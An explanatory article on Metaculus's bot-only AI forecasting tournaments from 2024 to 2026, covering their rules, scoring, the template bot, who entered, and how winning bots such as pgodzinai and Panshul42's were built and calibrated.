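# The bots in Metaculus's AI forecasting tournaments: who built them and how the winners worked

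## How the tournament works and who enters it

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where people put probabilities on future events, from election results to fuel prices. Since July 2024 it has also run tournaments only for bots, which are programs that read a question, gather information, ask one or more large language models for a forecast and submit the answer without human help. Metaculus launched the series as the AI Forecasting Benchmark and renamed it FutureEval in 2026. The organisers want to rank the bots and compare the best of them with Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays to answer some of the same questions. Forecasting suits this test because nobody knows the answers when the bots submit, so a model cannot have learned them in training.

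The Pros have won every published comparison, but their lead has shrunk. In the second quarter of 2025, they beat a team of bots by about 20 points per question, on a measure explained below. In the summer of 2026, their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### What a bot has to do

In the first tournament, Q3 2024, Metaculus opened five to ten questions each morning and left them open for 24 hours, so a bot's maker could keep up by starting it by hand once a day. By Spring 2026 that was impractical, because Metaculus was launching a question every two hours, day and night, and closing it after an hour and a half. In that time the bot has to pick up the question, research it, make a forecast and submit it through the site's API. Only the forecast in place when the question closes counts.

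Bots must forecast without human intervention. The 2024 rules barred makers from pasting in forecasts by hand, from letting their own opinion about a question influence the bot, and from looking at what the bot says about an open question and then adjusting it. Makers may improve their bots during a season and test them on questions that have already closed. The bots may use anything a human forecaster could find, including public forecasts on other platforms, but they cannot copy the Pros' forecasts because Metaculus keeps those hidden.

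Q3 and Q4 2024 had binary questions only. Since Q1 2025 there have been three types, and Metaculus gives an example of each from Spring 2026:

- A binary question takes one probability. Would Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026? The answer was yes.
- A multiple-choice question takes a probability for each option. Where would March 2026 rank among the warmest Marches on record, according to the US agency NOAA? The options were first, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower. The second option was right.
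- A numeric question takes a whole probability distribution. What would a gallon of regular gasoline cost on average in the United States in April 2026? The answer was $4.103.

That season, 56% of the questions were binary, 31% were numeric and 13% were multiple choice. Two thirds of the binary questions resolved No, compared with 80% in Q2 2025, so a bot that treats Yes and No as equally likely starts at a disadvantage.

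The way forecasts are submitted has sometimes favoured bots on numeric questions. People shape their forecasts on a screen, while bots send theirs as a list of numbers. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers could only be whole numbers and put all their probability in spikes on those numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the subject. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them. The API also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst answers.

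### How the scores work

Every score in the series is based on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this rule was chosen because forecasters do best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. The score also heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. On Metaculus' scale, which multiplies the logarithm by 100, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains about one point if the event happens and loses about 230 if it does not.

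The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, times 100. If three bots give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are about +93, +22 and −115. The scores on a question always add up to zero, and a score of zero means average accuracy. A *spot* peer score is the peer score at a single moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes.

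With only two forecasters, or two teams, the result is a head-to-head score. For a binary question that resolves Yes, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bot probability / Pro probability)

and for one that resolves No, it is

100 × ln((1 − bot probability) / (1 − Pro probability)).

A negative number means the bots did worse. One question in Q4 2024 was, in effect, whether Miami's coldest moment that December would be at least as warm as Anchorage's warmest. The leading bot gave this a 12% chance and the median Pro gave it 86%. It happened, so the bot scored 100 × ln(0.12 / 0.86), or −196.9. If it hadn't, the bot would have scored about 184. Because single questions can swing this far, a season's average over a hundred or so of them still has a wide margin of error. By comparison, when the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who answers 30% or 70% at random averages about 9 points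 less per question than one who always answers 50%.

For the main comparison, Metaculus takes ten Pros and the ten best bots and combines the forecasts within each team, using the median for binary questions. It picks the bots by their results on questions the Pros never saw, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. An earlier selection method produced a team of one bot in Q4 2024, which is why the Miami example has a single bot forecast. The Pros work under easier conditions. In Spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots forecast only in the last hour and a half, when they had the latest news.

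Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their spot peer scores rather than the average, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. A missed question counts as zero, which is also the average score, so missing questions lowers a strong bot's total but may raise a weak one's. In Spring 2026 winstonBot had an average good enough for the top five, but it had answered only 137 of the 297 scored questions and came 21st. An outage at a model provider or a badly formatted answer can therefore lower a bot's rank. Lost points also reduce its prize, because each bot's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of its summed score.

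### The template bot

Newcomers do not have to start from nothing. Metaculus publishes a template bot, with a video that promises a working entry in 30 minutes, and entrants may copy and change the code as they like. It works like this:

1. The bot sends the question to a search service and gets back a summary of recent news. The first version used Perplexity, an AI search engine. From Q4 2024 the usual choice was AskNews, a service that searches news articles.
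2. It fills in a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview, and supplies the question, its background, the exact conditions for a Yes, the news summary and today's date.
3. The model has to write down four things before it answers: the time left until the outcome is known, what happens if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No, and a scenario that leads to Yes. A reminder follows that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly.
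4. The model gives its probability.
5. The bot runs the same prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

Metaculus itself enters many copies of this bot under the name Metac Bots, with four in Q4 2024, 42 in Q2 2025 and more than 60 in Spring 2026. Nearly all use the same prompt and search service and differ only in the language model they call, so if one clearly outscores another, the most likely reason is the model. The same design can test other parts of the bot, as in Spring 2026, when eleven Metac Bots ran DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements. The Metac Bots also serve as a baseline for outside entrants. A bot that finishes well ahead of the Metac Bot running the same model is probably ahead because of its scaffold, meaning everything its maker has added around the model.

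The control also works over time, though less cleanly. The Metac Bot running OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and, in Q2 2025, 82nd of 96. The bot had hardly changed, so its decline suggests that its competitors got better. Metaculus calls this weak evidence because the bot's search service and prompt had changed slightly, OpenAI had altered GPT-4o, and ranks shift as competitors join or drop out. A second old bot, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell much less steadily, from 13th to 42nd, then 34th, then 54th. Even within one season the control is imperfect, since a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another.

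### Who enters

The field has grown fivefold in two years.

| Season | Bots in the field | Prize pool |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | $30,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | $30,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | $30,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | $30,000 |
| Fall 2025 | 134 | $50,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | $50,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | $50,000 |

Part of this growth comes from Metaculus itself, because the totals include its own Metac Bots. Outside entries roughly doubled in a year, from 54 in Q2 2025 to 111 in Spring 2026. A bot that placed near the bottom of the table in a recent season may have lost to several dozen versions of the template.

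Entering a bot costs little because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google donate model credits and AskNews provides searches. A bot can join at any point in the season and starts with zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard. Alongside the main tournament, Metaculus runs MiniBench, a two-week contest with a $1,000 pool and about 60 automatically generated questions, which many bot makers use for testing. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) puts the combined prizes for both at $175,000 a year.

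Hobbyists and students have done well under these terms. In Q2 2025 they took the top three places among makers outside Metaculus, just ahead of the startups, and in Spring 2026 hobbyists made up seven of the top ten. They may simply be most of the field, so these results don't show that they build better bots than companies. But makers have clearly not needed a company's resources to do well. Four of the prize-winning bots of Q4 2024 took their makers less than fifteen hours each.

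The companies include Preseen, an AI forecasting firm. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has been working with Preseen. Two bots with Preseen in their names reached the top ten in Spring 2026. Suppliers also compete. Robert Caulk, who wrote the AskNews template for the first tournament, also entered that tournament.

Academic researchers are much harder to identify because bots compete under usernames and the leaderboards do not list affiliations. Entrants who renew their AskNews access have to say whether they belong to a company or a lab or work independently, but "lab" could mean a university group or a commercial one. Readers can confidently identify few, if any, academic teams from the published results, so the rankings are not a reliable comparison of universities and industry.

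### How anyone knows what is inside a bot

Metaculus decided at the start not to make every entrant reveal their prompts and architecture, because it wanted companies with private methods to take part. But each bot must post a comment explaining its reasoning with every forecast, and prize winners must provide either their code or a description of how the bot works. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also required makers to let a staff member inspect their code.

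A few makers have published everything, but for most of the others, outsiders have only the maker's own account. Metaculus relayed the maker's description of the Spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, but declined to present any part of it as the cause of the bot's success.

The other main source is a survey that Metaculus sends out after each season. In early rounds, only prize winners had to answer. From Fall 2025, all entrants had to answer or lose their eligibility for the next season's prizes, according to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. That penalty matters little to entrants who don't expect to win. Of the 39 developers who answered for Fall 2025, 29 were prize winners, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, so any comparison between winners and other entrants relies on ten non-winners.

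The Spring 2026 round drew 58 responses. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers the 48 from makers who had a bot in the main tournament, less than half of the outside field. It tests how 33 features of the bots correlate with performance, using at most 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. With so many tests on so few bots, some features will look helpful by chance, so the analysis adjusts for that and describes its results as a source of hypotheses. The makers' advice to one another needs the same caution. Few of them can run two versions of a bot side by side on the same questions, so a maker who credits a prompt or a search tool for a good season is often guessing.

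## July 2024 to March 2025: the first winners and the strength of a simple prompt

In Q3 2024, Metaculus' own template bot, running GPT-4o, finished near the top of the 55 bots. It beat nearly all of the outside makers, including many whose bots used several cooperating agents or passed a question through a chain of prompts. Liptay (2024) wrote in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* that this surprised the organisers.

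Its exact rank is unclear. Molly and Liptay (2025), in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, put it third, while Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* puts it fourth. Fourth seems more likely, because Metaculus lists two outside bots, MWG and histerio, in second and third place, though that list may leave out Metaculus' own entries. But with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same prompt came last and scored worse than answering 50% to every question would have.

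A few questions could change a bot's rank substantially. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, an analysis from about two weeks before the season ended, ranks the GPT-4o bot 13th if every question counts equally and 6th if related questions count for less. For the second ranking, each question in a logically related group of N gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1), so each question in a group of three counts as half a question. The GPT-4o bot had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, and the weighting halved those losses.

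The Metac Bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 40th against the other bots but had the best score of any bot against the Pros. One reason for the difference was a question about whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave this a 1% chance and lost 383 points when it won, but the Pros had not forecast that question, so the loss didn't count in the comparison with them.

The nine bots in the Q3 team leaned towards Yes. When they forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time. They were also inconsistent across related questions. For example, the chance that the world's cryptocurrencies would be worth more than $1.5 trillion has to equal the chance of more than $2 trillion plus the chance of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. On sets of questions like this, the Pros' forecasts for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole, while the bot team's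 added up to 1.24 times. Most individual bots were considerably worse than the team.

### How pgodzinai won Q4 2024

Phil Godzin, a staff software engineer, set out to fix this inconsistency and won the next season with his bot, pgodzinai. He built it in 15 to 40 hours and earned $9,658, more than twice the second prize. MWG, GreeneiBot2, manticAI and histerio followed, and the template running OpenAI's o1-preview came sixth. On the questions that only bots answered, pgodzinai averaged 13.2 points, and none of its main rivals averaged more than 8.8. When Metaculus combined it with other leading bots, every combination scored worse than pgodzinai alone.

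Godzin suspects that much of his success came from the first step, in which a language model sorted the questions into related groups and then forecast each group together. To keep every question binary, Metaculus had split many multiple-choice questions into one Yes-or-No question per option. The probabilities in such a group should add up to 100%, but in Q3 the bots' totals had often passed 150%. Other groups covered a series of thresholds, such as whether President Biden would sign more than two executive orders, more than three, or more than four. In those groups, the probabilities should fall as the threshold rises.

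Inconsistent forecasts lose points whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, each outcome has its own question, and a bot gives each of them 50%. Its three logarithmic scores add up to 3 × ln(0.5), or −2.08. A bot that knows no more about the subject but gives each outcome one third gets ln(1/3) + 2 × ln(2/3), or −1.91. On Metaculus's scale, the second bot is certain to finish 17 points ahead.

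Many bots used either Perplexity or AskNews for research, and pgodzinai used both. Godzin gave Perplexity several paragraphs of advice on what to look for, with different instructions for competitions, market prices and diseases. The bot also fetched as many recent and older articles from AskNews as the service allowed. A language model then selected and summarised the relevant ones to keep unrelated news out of the forecasting prompt.

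That prompt described the model as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, and listed some principles of good forecasting. It included a reminder that under this kind of scoring 0.5% is very different from 5%, and warnings that the model had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes. The 35% figure would have worked against the lean towards Yes that Liptay had found in the Q3 bots.

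The bot ran this prompt eight times, three times on GPT-4o and five times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six. Suppose the eight runs gave 4, 8, 10, 12, 18, 22, 26 and 60%, and the bot dropped the lowest and the highest:

| Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 160 / 8 | 20% |
| Trimmed mean (pgodzinai) | 96 / 6 | 16% |
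| Median | (12 + 18) / 2 | 15% |

The 60% run may be based on a misreading of the question, or on something important that is missing from the other runs. Dropping the 60% and 4% runs gains about 5 points over the plain mean if the event does not happen and loses about 22 if it does, so trimming is better if the true chance is below about 18%. The trimmed mean still reflects the spread of the middle six runs more than the median does.

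Godzin did not use o1-preview, although the template did better with it than with either of his models. He expected to lose his advantage in Q1 2025, when Metaculus began asking multiple-choice and numeric questions directly and the format required the probabilities to be consistent. pgodzinai still qualified for the ten-bot team that season, so the grouping was probably not its only strength.

### Well calibrated, but less well informed

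The Pros still beat pgodzinai by 8.9 points per question, although the margin of error barely included a tie. Both sides' probabilities matched how often the events happened, so calibration does not explain the difference.

But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing about any particular question. If 35% of questions resolve Yes, someone who answers 35% every time is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates the questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. It is the average forecast on the Yes questions minus the average on the No questions. By this measure, pgodzinai scored 26 percentage points and the Pros scored 44. pgodzinai's average forecast on questions that resolved Yes was 50%.

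The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai. To close this gap, Godzin's bot needed better information or better reasoning about each question. Extremizing, which means using a formula to push every forecast further from 50%, would have made the bot overconfident, because its probabilities were already about right for the information it had.

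Molly and Liptay thought that pgodzinai generally considered the right factors but that the Pros were better at finding information. One question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The Pros knew Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion in its comments and gave it a 3% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points on the Pros because of a factual error.

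### Why the first three scores show no trend

In Q1 2025 the Pros won by a wider margin.

| Season | Bots in the team | Questions compared | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |

A change of 2.4 points is weak evidence for the subtitle of Molly and Liptay's Q4 report, "Bots Are Closing The Gap", because each interval is about 20 points wide. The drop in Q1 2025 is not clear evidence of a decline either. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true level could have been about −10 in all three seasons.

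The questions had also changed. In Q1 2025 the bots scored −37.5 on the 24 multiple-choice questions, compared with −9.8 on the 48 binary ones and −8.7 on the 20 numeric ones. These samples are small, but the bots' scores on binary questions alone were almost flat over the three seasons, at −11.3, −8.9 and −9.8. The Pros may also have improved, since they had practised as a team and had better AI tools for their research. Each of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the questions they shared.

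### A template bot comes first

The top bot of Q1 2025 was metac-o1, which ran the template with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Metaculus concluded that the base model matters most and that scaffolding adds a smaller gain.

The result is weaker evidence for a simple prompt than it looks. Most outside makers avoided o1 because of its cost, so the season hardly tested what a good scaffold could add to the best model. On binary questions alone, outside entrants ranked above metac-o1, and several Q4 leaders were again near the top. Its overall lead therefore depended on the new numeric and multiple-choice questions, which some makers struggled with. One called their bot "really bad" at numeric questions, and another lost many points to a bug that left too little probability outside the suggested range. The template may have won partly because it handled the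 new formats without serious mistakes.

Metaculus also entered metac-o1 in its Quarterly Cup, an open tournament for people, where it came 25th of 617. The template running GPT-4o came 547th. The 25th place overstates metac-o1's skill, because the Cup rewards forecasters who answer every question and update often, which is easy for a program. It was also lucky that one question was about how well Metaculus' two bots would do in the Cup. metac-o1 forecast its own rank much better than the human crowd did, which lifted it from 34th place to 25th.

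Metaculus also used the template to compare search services, running o1 separately with AskNews, Perplexity and Exa. The AskNews version did best, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### Mantic and twsummerbot

Mantic, a startup that develops AI forecasting, was the best outside entrant. Its bot, manticAI, came third, behind two of Metaculus' own bots. Mantic's team of five made small changes throughout the season and tested each one. The bot used news, Wikipedia, economic and financial data, and other people's forecasts, and applied basic techniques such as starting from base rates and favouring the status quo.

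OpenAI's o3-mini made the final forecasts. Mantic chose it because it did well in the company's own tests and was fast and fairly cheap. The team had also noticed that reasoning models such as o3-mini gave more consistent forecasts when given the same information again. Mantic planned to replace o3-mini with its own models during the next season. o3-mini ranked below o1 on general leaderboards, so if it was also the weaker forecaster, Mantic's data and methods probably compensated for some of the difference.

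A hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot gives stronger evidence that scaffolding can help. It ran on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini and came 8th of 45, while the template running GPT-4o came 44th. Twsummerbot's average score was 5.51 (95% interval 0.42 to 10.61) and the template's was −5.53 (−9.60 to −1.46), a difference of 11 points. For a rough comparison, moving the template from GPT-4o to o1-preview had raised its score by about 5 points in Q4.

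The model in twsummerbot could call tools as it went and decide what to look up next, instead of working from a single news summary. The bot made 50 to 100 model calls per question. Its maker, who worked alone and had professional software experience, estimated that it took between two weeks and a month of full-time work. He said he put about as much effort into research as into reasoning.

Metaculus could not tell which part of the scaffold had helped. It also singled out twsummerbot because the contrast was so large. Some other prize winners had barely beaten the template bot using the same model, and others mixed several models, which made the comparison difficult. Twsummerbot answered only 263 of the season's 424 questions, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same questions. Still, it had come 8th in Q3 and 9th in Q4, and three top-ten finishes in a row are unlikely to be luck.

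### What the prize winners reported

In the Q4 survey, thirteen makers whose bots had scored above average described their methods. About three quarters asked a model for several forecasts and took the mean or median. Only one used a fine-tuned model, meaning one given extra training for the task, and half made fewer than 20 model calls. The time they spent working on their bots ranged from less than eight hours to more than a month.

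All ten prize winners who answered in Q1 2025 combined several forecasts. Other techniques were less common:

| Technique | Winners using it, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Estimating base rates explicitly | 5 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | 5 |
| Checking similar questions on Metaculus or prediction markets | 4 |
| Having the model criticise its own forecast | 3 |
| Adjusting for past calibration errors | 3 |
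| Breaking the question into smaller ones | 3 |
| Running code | 2 |
| Extremizing | 1 |

The table can't show which of these techniques helped, because only one maker who didn't win a prize replied, and the losing bots may have used them just as often. Among the eleven makers who replied, those who spent more time on their bots tended to rank lower. The correlation was 0.43, which is not significant by the usual test, since with so few bots it would have to reach about 0.6.

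Even so, several makers had begun to doubt that their extra work was helping. One thought that newer reasoning models with search tools could now beat cheaper models with "lots of tools and logic". Another was leaving the competition after nine months because they had decided that the newest model, given a one-line prompt, did better than the bot they had built.

Several of them still thought the research could be improved. One maker, who had entered all three tournaments, warned that a single false item in the research could badly distort a forecast, and that averaging several runs only partly made up for it. Another advised reading what the bot had retrieved to check that it was accurate and complete. A third had the bot take screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question and pass them to a model, so that the model could identify the exact figure Metaculus would use.

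## April to December 2025: layered research, calibration and trained models

In Q2 2025 the Pros won by their widest margin so far. The team of ten bots scored −20.03 against them over 93 questions (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41), and each Pro again outscored every bot. The bots scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions, −23.2 on numeric questions and −14.8 on binary ones. The binary score was lower than in any earlier season, so the newer question formats may not explain the whole deficit. But there were only 55 binary questions, so the drop could be chance. When Metaculus asked Pros about their own improvement, they said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

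### How Panshul42 won Q2 2025

Panshul42 built the best bot of Q2 2025, spent 41 to 80 hours on it, won $7,550 and published the code. Second prize went to pgodzinai, the winner of Q4 2024, and third to CumulativeBot, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*.

Panshul42's bot wrote separate research reports for each question. One took the outside view, which is how often similar events have happened before, and another took the inside view, which is the particulars of the case. For a question about whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, the outside view might be how often it has cut them in similar conditions, while the inside view would cover the latest inflation figures and officials' recent statements. The template's single news summary tends to give the model plenty of recent detail but little information about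 how often similar events have happened.

At first Panshul42 got these reports from Perplexity and from AskNews' DeepNews service. He later switched to agentic search, in which a model generates each new search based on the results so far, over six or seven steps. The bot ran Google searches through a service called Serper and downloaded the web pages through another, Bright Data.

Five model runs then made forecasts from the research: two of Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later Sonnet 4), two of OpenAI's o4-mini and one of OpenAI's o3. According to *Forecasting bot*, Panshul42's public description of the code, the bot averaged the five answers, counting o3's twice. If the first four runs gave 10, 14, 12 and 18% and o3 gave 30%, the forecast would be (10 + 14 + 12 + 18 + 2 × 30) / 6, or 19%. This gave a third of the weight to o3, the best forecaster among the models Metaculus tested that season, and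 the other runs could partly offset its mistakes.

Panshul42 improved the bot mostly by reading its output and judging the reasoning. He also compared its forecasts with the Metaculus community's, on about 35 questions at a time. He advised other makers to work out whether each bad forecast came from missing information or poor reasoning. He thought a better prompt could fix some reasoning errors, but systematic ones needed a better model.

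Despite all this work, Panshul42's bot finished only slightly ahead of metac-o3, the template running o3. It scored 5,899 points to metac-o3's 5,131, a difference of about 2 points per question, and their margins of error overlapped considerably. Metac-o3 came first on multiple-choice questions. However, the comparison may understate the scaffold's contribution, because models other than o3 had two thirds of the weight in Panshul42's forecasts.

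### The model or the scaffold

Metaculus again concluded that the base model matters more than the scaffold. The best evidence comes from two of its own bots, which used the same prompt and news service. The one running o3 came 2nd, while the one running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 18th with 1,535 points, roughly 10 points per question behind the o3 bot.

The clearest gain from a scaffold was about half as large. TomL2bot also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and came 8th with 3,288 points. It averaged 9.53 points per question (95% interval 5.15 to 13.91), while the template averaged 4.59 (−0.41 to 9.6). If the two averages were independent, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of nearly 7, so it could be luck.

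Tom, who made TomL2bot, had written the original prompts for the Metac Bots when he worked at Metaculus. His own bot was fairly simple. He concentrated on the final prompt, read many of the bot's answers, combined several forecasts per question and capped them. He also tried having the bot consult Metaculus forecasts on similar questions, but found this didn't help.

As with o1 in Q1, the cost of the best model weakens the comparison. Few bot makers who requested free credits asked for o3, so most scaffolds ran on weaker models than metac-o3 did.

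Metaculus also considered another explanation, that good scaffolds exist but are much rarer than bad ones. An experiment by Metaculus' Benjamin Wilson gives this some support. He wrote a program that started from the template's prompt, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate alternatives, and then altered and combined the best of them until it had tried 100 prompts. He ran the top few on 230 new questions. Because those questions were still open, he scored each forecast as if the Metaculus community's probability were the true one. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0, and the highest possible score was 38.8.

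| Model | Template's prompt | Better of the two new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.35 | 11.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.02 | 21.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.30 | 18.11 |

GPT-4.1 with the new prompt did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 with the template's prompt. Many of the other prompts did worse than the template's, so a bot maker who rewrites the prompt without testing it could easily lose points.

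But GPT-4.1's improvement disappeared in live competition. In Fall 2025 the new prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the template's prompt averaged 4.71, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's (2026) review of its own and other groups' research. One possible reason is that Wilson's scoring rewarded agreement with the crowd, and a prompt can bring a model closer to the crowd without making it more accurate.

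### What the other Q2 winners reported

Nineteen prize winners described their bots after Q2. Those who combined several forecasts scored 1,799 points more over the season than those who did not (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), or about 5 points more per question, after an adjustment for missed questions. The number of model calls had a correlation of 0.40 with the score, perhaps because combining forecasts requires more calls. The hours a maker spent had a weaker correlation with the score, at 0.20.

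Two makers stressed the importance of fetching the pages that a question links to. One of them took a few days to realise this, which they called a major disadvantage. Another maker's biggest loss came from an error with millions on a numeric question.

One maker's bot leaned towards Yes, so the maker withheld every binary forecast above 50%. This avoided some losses, but other bots answered the skipped questions correctly and overtook it. The maker concluded that a newer model and several runs per question would have worked better.

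### Fall 2025: the plain template comes 14th

By Fall 2025, 34 of the 39 makers who answered Metaculus' survey were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Because the models differed less, the effect of the scaffolds was easier to see. The best plain template bot came 14th of 134, and a version with agentic search came 10th, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus' series of comparisons with the Pros does not include Fall 2025, so there is no score to compare with Q2's −20.03.

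The top five scaffolded bots beat their baselines by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus describes this as worth about nine months of progress in base models. It estimates that newer models raise the score by about 0.9 points a month, so the conversion is:

- 5 / 0.9 = 5.6 months for the smallest gain
- 8 / 0.9 = 8.9 months for the middle of the range
- 11 / 0.9 = 12.2 months for the largest gain

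The rate of 0.9 points a month is plausible, since Metaculus puts the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 at roughly 16 points and OpenAI released them 18 months apart. But "nine months" is the midpoint of a range that runs from less than six months to a year. The figure also covers only five bots, which Metaculus picked because they had finished at the top, where good luck is more common, so a typical scaffold probably gained less. Metaculus adds that a scaffold adds this much only "on top of the right model".

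The best open-source bot of the season was nostreambot, which came 9th. Its maker, Jan Flatley-Feldman, took the median of forecasts from several frontier models. He included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the others', and averaging only cancels out errors that the models don't share. For numeric questions, he used Panshul42's method of drawing a smooth curve through the percentiles a model gives. Some of the bot's largest losses were unrelated to forecasting skill. It lost 80 points on one question because of a bug with units, and about 150 because it missed ten questions.

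### What the Fall winners did differently

Metaculus compared the prize winners in the Fall survey with the ten other makers, and also looked for differences among the winners.

| Feature | Finding |
|---|---|
| Number of research sources | Winners averaged 1.75 and non-winners 1.00; correlation with score +0.42 among all 39 makers |
| Model calls per question | Winners averaged about 28 and non-winners 7 |
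| Looking up similar past questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners; little difference among winners |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | Correlation with score +0.38 among winners |
| Capping forecasts | 38% of winners; correlation with score +0.48 among winners |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners |

The correlations for base rates and capping depend on very few bots. Seven of the top 15 winners (47%) capped their forecasts, compared with four of the lower half (29%). For base rates, the counts were six and one. Several features also go with a larger budget, since the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question and the lower half about $0.50. Extra sources and extra model calls both cost money, so the survey can't show which of them helped. None of the features tested in the Spring 2026 survey had a significant correlation after adjustment for the number of tests.

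Combining forecasts was too common to explain the differences between winners, but several makers said that cutting the number of runs to save money had backfired. The time makers spent had almost no correlation with their scores (0.08), though very little time was rarely enough to win a prize. Most non-winners were among those who had spent the least time, and every maker who reported more than 80 hours won a prize.

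The choice of search service seems to matter less than the number of sources. AskNews led in Q1 and again in Q2 when paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with DeepSeek-R1 it came third, behind two versions of Perplexity. Metaculus compared Q1, Q2 and Fall 2025 and found that no service had a significant advantage or stayed ahead from season to season. Each service may find articles that the others miss, which would explain why using two or three together could help even if none is better alone.

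How a bot searches may matter too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another forecasting system, describes a test in which agentic search, which adapts to what it finds, beat search that did not adapt. Metaculus' agentic version placed 10th in Fall 2025, which also suggests that agentic search helps, though this is only one bot in one season.

### Platt scaling

Bots can also improve a forecast after the model has made it. Language models often hedge, giving 20% when events of that kind happen only 11% of the time. If the error is consistent, a formula can correct it. The usual one is Platt scaling:

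p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The maker chooses the values of a and b that would have worked best on questions with known answers. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is between 0 and 1, they move towards it. A positive b raises every forecast, and a negative b lowers every forecast, which can correct a lean towards Yes.

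If a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 20% becomes 11%. Multiplying the logit by 1.5 raises the odds to the power of 1.5, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8. Extremizing is therefore a special case of Platt scaling, but Platt scaling uses past results to determine whether forecasts should become more extreme at all.

When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to the bots' forecasts from Q1 and Q2 2025, their average Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Both gains were statistically significant, but Metaculus calls them small. For a binary question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better. A forecaster who is 13 percentage points away from the true chance on every binary question scores about 0.017 worse on average than one who gives the true chance.

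Even a smaller gain can decide a close comparison. Phan and colleagues had reported that their system beat the Metaculus community on 177 questions with known answers, scoring 0.0934 against the community's 0.0952 (lower is better). Without Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0999 and would have lost. Nobody had applied the same correction to the community's forecasts.

The correction can also make forecasts worse if the past questions are a poor guide to the new ones. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, from Spring 2026, one maker says they dropped a similar adjustment because it took too much probability away from the right answers.

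### When capping pays

Capping is a cruder correction that affects only the most confident forecasts. Suppose a bot gives an event a 99.9% chance and its maker has capped forecasts at 97%. If the event happens, the cap lowers the bot's score by 100 × ln(0.999 / 0.97), or about 3 points. If it doesn't, the cap raises the score by 100 × ln(0.03 / 0.001), or about 340 points. The gain and loss balance on average if such events fail to happen about 0.9% of the time.

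The cap raises a bot's score if more than about one in 116 of these forecasts is wrong. If the bot is right 99.9% of the time, the cap would lower its score by about 2.6 points per forecast. But a season has only a few hundred questions, and a bot is this confident on only some of them, so its maker may see no errors even when the true error rate is above 1%.

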